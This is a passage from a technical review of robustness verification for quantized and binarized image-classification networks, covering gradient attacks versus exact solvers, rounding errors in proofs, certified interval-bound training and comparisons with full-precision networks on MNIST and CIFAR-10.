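| Derivative of tanh, steepness adjusted during training | 35.2% | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Same, with the verifier's adversarial examples added to training | 35.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

PGD with the usual clipped straight-through estimator gave twice the true robust accuracy. It also ranked the second network slightly above the third, although the third is over five points more robust. An error of 12 points is twice the advantage that Defensive Quantization showed under PGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1-bit activations. Those networks were larger and kept their weights in full precision, so the error on them could be different.

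The same solver can verify an ensemble that gives a prediction only when its members agree. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, an attacker could fool the better of two binarized networks on 22.4% of images and the ensemble of both on 17.2%. Using the ensemble reduced clean accuracy from 96.4% to 93.3%. Unlike the results for the ensemble of Bernhard and colleagues, these attack success rates hold against an attacker who knows every member.

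### Proofs for the wrong precision

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers and ignore rounding. For a quantized network, the result can be wrong in both directions, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*

A network can be robust at two precisions and vulnerable at one in between, because adding bits does not steadily bring the answer closer to the real-valued one. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with one, two and three binary digits after the point. If the decision boundary is at 0.3, the unrounded value and the one- and three-digit versions lie above it, but the two-digit version lies below.

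Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 890 neurons, rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits, and checked each version's robustness exactly for perturbations of up to 1 or 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. For 25% of the 244 images they could compare, a robustness proof for the real-valued network did not hold for the 6-bit version. Many of these failures reflect the 6-bit network's much lower accuracy even without an attack. At 10 bits, the proof failed for one image, and one other image was robust only in the rounded network.

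They also checked iterative FGSM against the exact results. It missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits and none at 10 bits. Gradient attacks therefore seem fairly reliable at these precisions, unlike on the binarized networks above.

Exact verification is slow for networks that use several bits. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard in general, whereas the real-valued version is NP-complete and so probably easier. But they reduced the median time for a 6-bit MNIST network from 47 minutes to 5 seconds, mainly by calculating in advance which neurons could reach the ends of their range.

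The difference between real arithmetic and the arithmetic hardware performs remains a problem for current tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic. In earlier years, the competition tolerated small violations when checking adversarial examples, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the perturbed input to stay exactly within its limits, but a counterexample whose output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earns full points. Such a counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof, so both tools can still score.

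Binarized networks largely avoid the problem because they compute with whole numbers, but a verifier can still contain bugs. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, whereas a claim that none exists requires trust in the solver. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that writes out every step of its proof for a separate, formally verified program to check. It produced checked proofs for 99% of the robust cases in the benchmark, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. The checker also exposed a bug in the new solver. For networks that are not robust, a related tool estimates how many adversarial inputs exist, with checked answers for 86% of these queries.

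### Training with interval bounds

Verification is easier if a network is trained for it. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) trains networks this way by passing ranges through them instead of single values.

Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2, its 8-bit inputs are 100 and 50, and an attacker can change each input by at most 2. The weighted sum is 200 without an attack and can change by at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, so it lies between 190 and 210. If the network then divides by 16 and rounds down, the output lies between 11 and 13. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so we only need to round the two ends of the range. The image is robust if the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class.

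Training penalizes overlaps between these score ranges, using a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. A poor gradient can make training less effective, but it can't invalidate the guarantee, which comes from the forward calculation with the real rounding.

The ranges can be too wide because the method ignores how neurons depend on one another. If the next layer subtracts the neuron's output from itself, the true result is 0, but the calculated range is −2 to 2. If this leaves an image undecided, the verifier splits the range of possible inputs in two and tries again, while also searching for adversarial examples with PGD. This procedure must eventually finish because a quantized network has finitely many inputs.

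With 8-bit weights and activations and 20 seconds per image, Lechner and colleagues report these verified accuracies:

| Dataset | Clean | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

They compare the 95.6% on MNIST with 53% for the earlier 6-bit network. But at that budget, Henzinger and colleagues' solver had finished on only 56% of the images, so its time limit may account for much of the difference.

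On CIFAR-10, the method produced either an accurate network or a verifiable one, but not both. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the quantizer's limited range, which made certified training harder. During training, the bounds calculated for the activations reached the ends of this range, where clipping makes the gradient zero, even though the activations themselves did not.

### Comparison with full precision

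Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with published results for full-precision networks of the same architecture. The table uses their larger binarized network and the smaller full-precision one, because the larger full-precision results cover only 1,000 images and leave up to 24% undecided:

| Dataset and budget | Binarized, clean | Binarized, verified | Full precision, clean | Full precision, verified | Full precision, undecided |
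|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 40.5% | 20.3% | 2.5% |

The binarized networks are faster to verify, taking 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per image compared with 5 to 66. But their verified accuracy is lower in three of the four cases, with a gap of 15 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Their lead of 2.3 points at 8/255 could disappear if the undecided images are robust.

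Even a clear lead for the binarized networks would not show that one-bit weights and activations cause robustness. The two groups of networks were trained differently, and the binarized ones also round their input with a step size of twice the maximum perturbation. This rounding alone protects digit images that are nearly black and white.

Giacobbe and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of rounding, because all their networks are copies of one trained network:

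| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Verified accuracy | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Difference (points) | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

No quantized version had higher verified accuracy than the original. The difference between clean and verified accuracy ranged from 2.9 to 5.3 points, a spread of only six images, and showed no trend. Rounding lowered robust accuracy here mainly by lowering clean accuracy. These proofs cover a small MNIST network at tiny perturbation budgets, and do not cover the 1- to 4-bit activations that had the largest reported gains in PGD experiments.
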